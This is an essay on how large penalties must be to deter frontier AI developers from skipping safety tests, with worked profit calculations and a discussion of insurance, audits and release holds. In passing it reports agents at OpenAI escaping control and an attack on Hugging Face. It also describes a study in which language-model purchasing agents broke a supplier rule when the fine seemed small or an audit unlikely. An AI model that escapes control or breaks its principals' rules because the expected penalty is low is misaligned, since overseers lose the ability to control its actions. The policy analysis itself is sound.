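A lead over rivals is the hardest gain to value. Customers who choose the first good model may stay with it, and the model can help build its successor. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that delaying a release for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. If so, a lead of a few weeks could be worth far more than the sales made in that time, and the extra value would not appear in any company's accounts.

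### What six weeks is worth

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

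Anthropic has not said what the delay will cost. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If the next model raises revenue by 10%, and half of the extra revenue is profit, a six-week delay would cost about $392 million in profit. The cost could be lower, because the company can use the time and computers for other work and may still release the model on schedule. It could also be higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

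The delay also shows that developers consider more than money. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. A smaller penalty, or none, may be enough for a developer that would have waited anyway. The calculation below assumes a developer that would not have waited without a penalty.

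### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $50 billion a year. A new model will raise that by 10%, and half of the extra revenue will be profit. The developer skips some required safety tests and releases the model four weeks early. Its gain is:

$50 billion × 10% × 4/52 × 50% ≈ $192 million

The break-even penalty is this gain divided by the chance that the developer has to pay. The table compares it with the $1 million that California's SB 53 allows for one violation and with the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue, which is $1.5 billion in this example.

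| Chance of paying | Break-even penalty | Expected profit left with a $1 million penalty | Expected profit left with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $385 million | $192 million | Loss of $558 million |
| 1 in 4 | $769 million | $192 million | Loss of $183 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1.9 billion | $192 million | $42 million |
| 1 in 100 | $19.2 billion | $192 million | $177 million |

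The $1 million penalty makes no visible difference in any row. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of paying, a court would have to find 769 violations to remove the gain, far more than it is likely to find under SB 53.

The European fine makes the early release unprofitable if the developer has at least a 13% chance of paying it. That threshold is the same for developers of any size because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue.

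However, the 3% is only a maximum. If the European Commission imposed 1.58% of revenue, as Italy's regulator did on OpenAI, the threshold would rise to 24%. The EU also bases the cap on the previous year's revenue, so the cap is a smaller share of current revenue when a developer is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier. If the developer in the example had grown tenfold in a year, its maximum fine would be $150 million, and the early release would be profitable even if the fine were certain.

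### Which assumption matters most

The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the gain. The most important assumptions are therefore those that could be most inaccurate.

| Change to the example | Gain | Break-even penalty at 1 in 4 | Break-even penalty at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | $769 million | $1.9 billion |
| Revenue of $68 billion | $262 million | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
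| Margin of 20% | $77 million | $308 million | $769 million |
| Release one week early | $48 million | $192 million | $481 million |
| Model adds 2% to revenue | $38 million | $154 million | $385 million |
| Model adds 30% to revenue | $577 million | $2.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

A court can read a developer's revenue in its accounts and estimate its margin fairly reliably. Anthropic kept 52% of its second-quarter revenue after paying for computing power, but its adjusted operating margin, which also counts most other costs, was 19%. The 52% figure is the better guide to the gain from a few weeks of extra sales, because those sales require more computing power but not more researchers. Trivago's average profit margin was a poor measure of its gain for the same reason.

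The effect of a new model on revenue is much less certain. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from better models.

The chance that the developer will have to pay is the most uncertain input. For a shortfall inside a company, one in four and one in a hundred are both defensible guesses, but the break-even penalty is 25 times larger at one in a hundred.

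The example also leaves out the value of a lead over rivals. If a tenth of the new model's business would otherwise have gone to a rival, and that business stays for a year, the developer gains another $250 million. Before the share sale, press reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. An advantage that raised the value of such a company by a tenth of 1% would be worth at least $1.5 billion, about eight times the example's gain of $192 million. That figure is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

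### Harm that no one can be made to pay for

Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that no penalty can take more than a firm owns, so a firm that could do more harm than that has too little reason to be careful. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a later model of AI liability, describes the effective ceiling as "reachable capital rather than the legal award".

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay for most disasters. But suppose a developer with that much money runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $122 million a year because it can't pay more than it has. If a precaution costing $500 million a year would remove the risk, it would prevent twice as much expected harm as it cost, but the developer would save money by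 not taking it.

The owners of a successful developer also risk losing its future profits, which investors may value at far more than its cash. The problem is therefore worse for a small developer that can build an equally dangerous model, but SB 53's penalties do not apply to small developers.

Some disasters would leave no court to hear the case, so the threat of a later penalty could not affect the decisions that cause them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A court can penalize the safety shortfall itself before anyone is hurt, and a large developer can afford $769 million.

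That still requires someone to notice the shortfall, and no outsider could have counted the times OpenAI lost control of its agents and didn't disclose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes regular audits by independent experts with access to confidential information, including how developers use models internally. If audits raised the chance that a developer pays the penalty from one in ten to one in two, the break-even penalty in the example would fall from $1.9 billion to $385 million.

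An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise the auditors. They also say that the two most demanding kinds of audit, which would protect best against deception by the developer, are not yet feasible.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A court cannot collect damages from a developer ruined by a disaster, but it can collect them after a smaller accident that might have become one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in these near misses to reflect the larger risk the developer took. Courts would award them even if nobody had been malicious or reckless, which would be a significant change in American law.

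Suppose weak safeguards create a 10% chance each year of a small accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion. The expected harm from the disaster is $500 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $5 billion to the damages for each small accident. A developer as rich as Anthropic could pay $5 billion, but not $500 billion.

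The award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. The right sum is $500 million if the chance of disaster is 0.01%, and $50 billion if it is 1%. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while other experts consider it negligible, so a jury could hear honest estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. An award of $5 billion would be 500 times the damage from the accident, and the Ninth Circuit allowed a ratio of only 4 to 1 in the TransUnion case. A higher ratio might be defensible because courts may consider the harm that could have happened. Partly for that reason, the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), but its later decisions have been stricter.

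A near miss may also have no victim willing to sue. Hugging Face could claim damages for the July attack, but if agents escape and harm nobody, there is no victim to bring a case. A state could solve this by seeking a civil penalty calculated the same way.

The proposal could also lead developers to hide their accidents. OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily, and it might have been much less willing if disclosure had exposed it to $5 billion in damages.

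### When a fine becomes a price

Meta's staff compared the fines they expected with the revenue from scam advertisements, as if a fine were one more business cost. A low fine can even increase violations, because it may suggest that breaking the rule is acceptable for anyone who pays. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports this effect in a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for extra care.

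*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing agent, told to watch costs, and chose a printer toner supplier. A state rule required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. It fell from 100% to 34% in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4. The other declines were smaller, and some could be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 trials.

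The models that switched had done the arithmetic correctly, because breaking the rule saved $2,400 and the fine was the same amount and unlikely to be imposed. When the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time. This suggests that the problem is a fine below the break-even level, not the mention of a fine. Even the small fine in the experiment equalled the saving, whereas a $1 million penalty is about 0.5% of the gain from the early release.

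News of enforcement raised compliance more than the size of the fine might suggest. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the rule was softer and an audit was unlikely, but 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had been fined. The paper mills responded similarly to a neighbour's fine.

Neither study is about managers at a frontier developer, who have to think about investors, staff and the press as well as the fine. The day-care result may not apply to a firm that never felt guilty. The experiment is most relevant to companies that let AI agents make decisions like these.

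### When a weak standard makes AI less safe

Weak rules can also backfire even without low fines. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies invest in safety in turn and share the revenue, which rises with the final product's safety.

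In the simplest version, suppose the companies share the revenue equally and have the same costs. With no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose the law requires a minimum of 0.45, but only from the company that adapts the system. If the developer contributes nothing, the adapting company must supply all 0.45 units itself, and it still makes a small profit. The developer earns slightly less revenue but spends nothing on safety, so it is better off, while the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

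A minimum of 0.60 would raise safety to 0.60, and a minimum below 0.375 would change nothing. Standards do damage when they are high enough for the developer to rely on but lower than what the companies would have achieved anyway. In the paper's numerical examples, rules on both companies avoid this problem.

The model assumes that penalties are severe enough for everybody to obey, so it covers low standards but not low fines. It also does not describe California's law, which regulates the developer. It would be more relevant if lawmakers regulated only the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use developers' AI models.

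### The case against very high penalties

One objection to raising a $1 million penalty cap to several billion dollars is that larger penalties make concealment more valuable. Suppose a developer with a one-in-four chance of paying $769 million can reduce that chance to one in ten by keeping fewer records. Its expected penalty falls by $115 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on hiding the shortfall. With a $1 million penalty, the same reduction would be worth only $150,000.

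High penalties can also discourage useful work, such as testing a model without safeguards to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. If each test has a 1% chance of causing an accident, a $769 million penalty adds about $7.7 million to the expected cost of each test. The developer may then run fewer tests and know less about its model.

A penalty that bankrupts a developer would hurt customers and staff who did nothing wrong. A LawAI commentary defends California's vetoed bill and New York's RAISE Act partly because they cap penalties at a level "unlikely to be ruinous". But $769 million is about 1.5% of annual revenue in the example, so a penalty could be far from trivial without being ruinous.

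Lawmakers can reduce these problems by penalising developers for failing to isolate and monitor dangerous tests, rather than for every accident. Careful developers could then keep testing without much fear of punishment. A separate, larger penalty for destroying records or lying to investigators would make concealment riskier.

### Penalties that follow the gain

A daily penalty suits a gain that grows with each day of early release. The developer gains about $6.9 million a day, so if it has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty must exceed about $27 million a day to outweigh the gain. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sets a minimum of $1 million a day, or $28 million over the four weeks. That is less than the gain even if the developer is certain to pay, although a court could impose more. A daily penalty also gives a developer that has already broken the rule a reason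 to stop.

A penalty set as a multiple of the gain adjusts to the size of the developer and the value of the model. But a court would have to estimate the gain, and would probably leave out the value of a lead over competitors. The court could follow Stivers's suggestion for free services and presume that the developer gained everything it earned from the model before completing the tests, unless the developer proves a lower figure.

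A lower penalty for developers that report their own shortfalls would help with detection. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of paying an $800 million penalty, which makes its expected penalty $200 million. If it would pay $195 million for reporting itself, it saves money by reporting but still loses money on the early release, which earned only $192 million.

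The size of the reduction matters. Under a complete amnesty, such as the 60-day correction period that business groups wanted in California, a developer could release a model early, keep the profit and then report itself.

### Executives, insurers and holds on release

Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decisions. A $1 million penalty that a developer would ignore could matter a lot to the manager who approved a release. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and a similar duty could cover safety reports. But a company can often pay its executives' legal costs, and founders with billions of dollars in shares may gain more from a lead over competitors than they could lose in penalties. Personal liability could also make good safety staff reluctant to take responsibility for difficult decisions. It seems best suited to knowing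 lies and deliberate concealment.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for part of its risk before any accident happens. An insurer that would have to cover the damage has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for weak safeguards. This partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because a small developer would need insurance for harm too large for it to pay for.

Insurance could work well for accidents costing up to a few billion dollars, but it cannot cover the worst disasters. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In January 2026, new exclusions let insurers leave generative AI out of their policies, which Bauer treats as a sharp fall in the liability that providers can credibly accept. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such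 exclusions, and to require their frontier AI suppliers to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

A hold on release prevents the gain instead of penalizing it. If a developer cannot sell a model until it passes its tests, skipping them brings no earlier revenue, and nobody has to estimate the gain or the chance of detection. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models.

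In the example, a four-week hold on a model that turns out to be safe costs the developer $192 million in profit, and its customers lose four weeks' use of a better product. Regulators also need enough expert staff to finish their reviews on time. Established companies may find the process easier to afford than new ones.

A hold on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Rules for that kind of risk have to apply inside the company. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer respects such a wait. Partly for this reason, Amodei's outline for legislation includes independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.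 Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.
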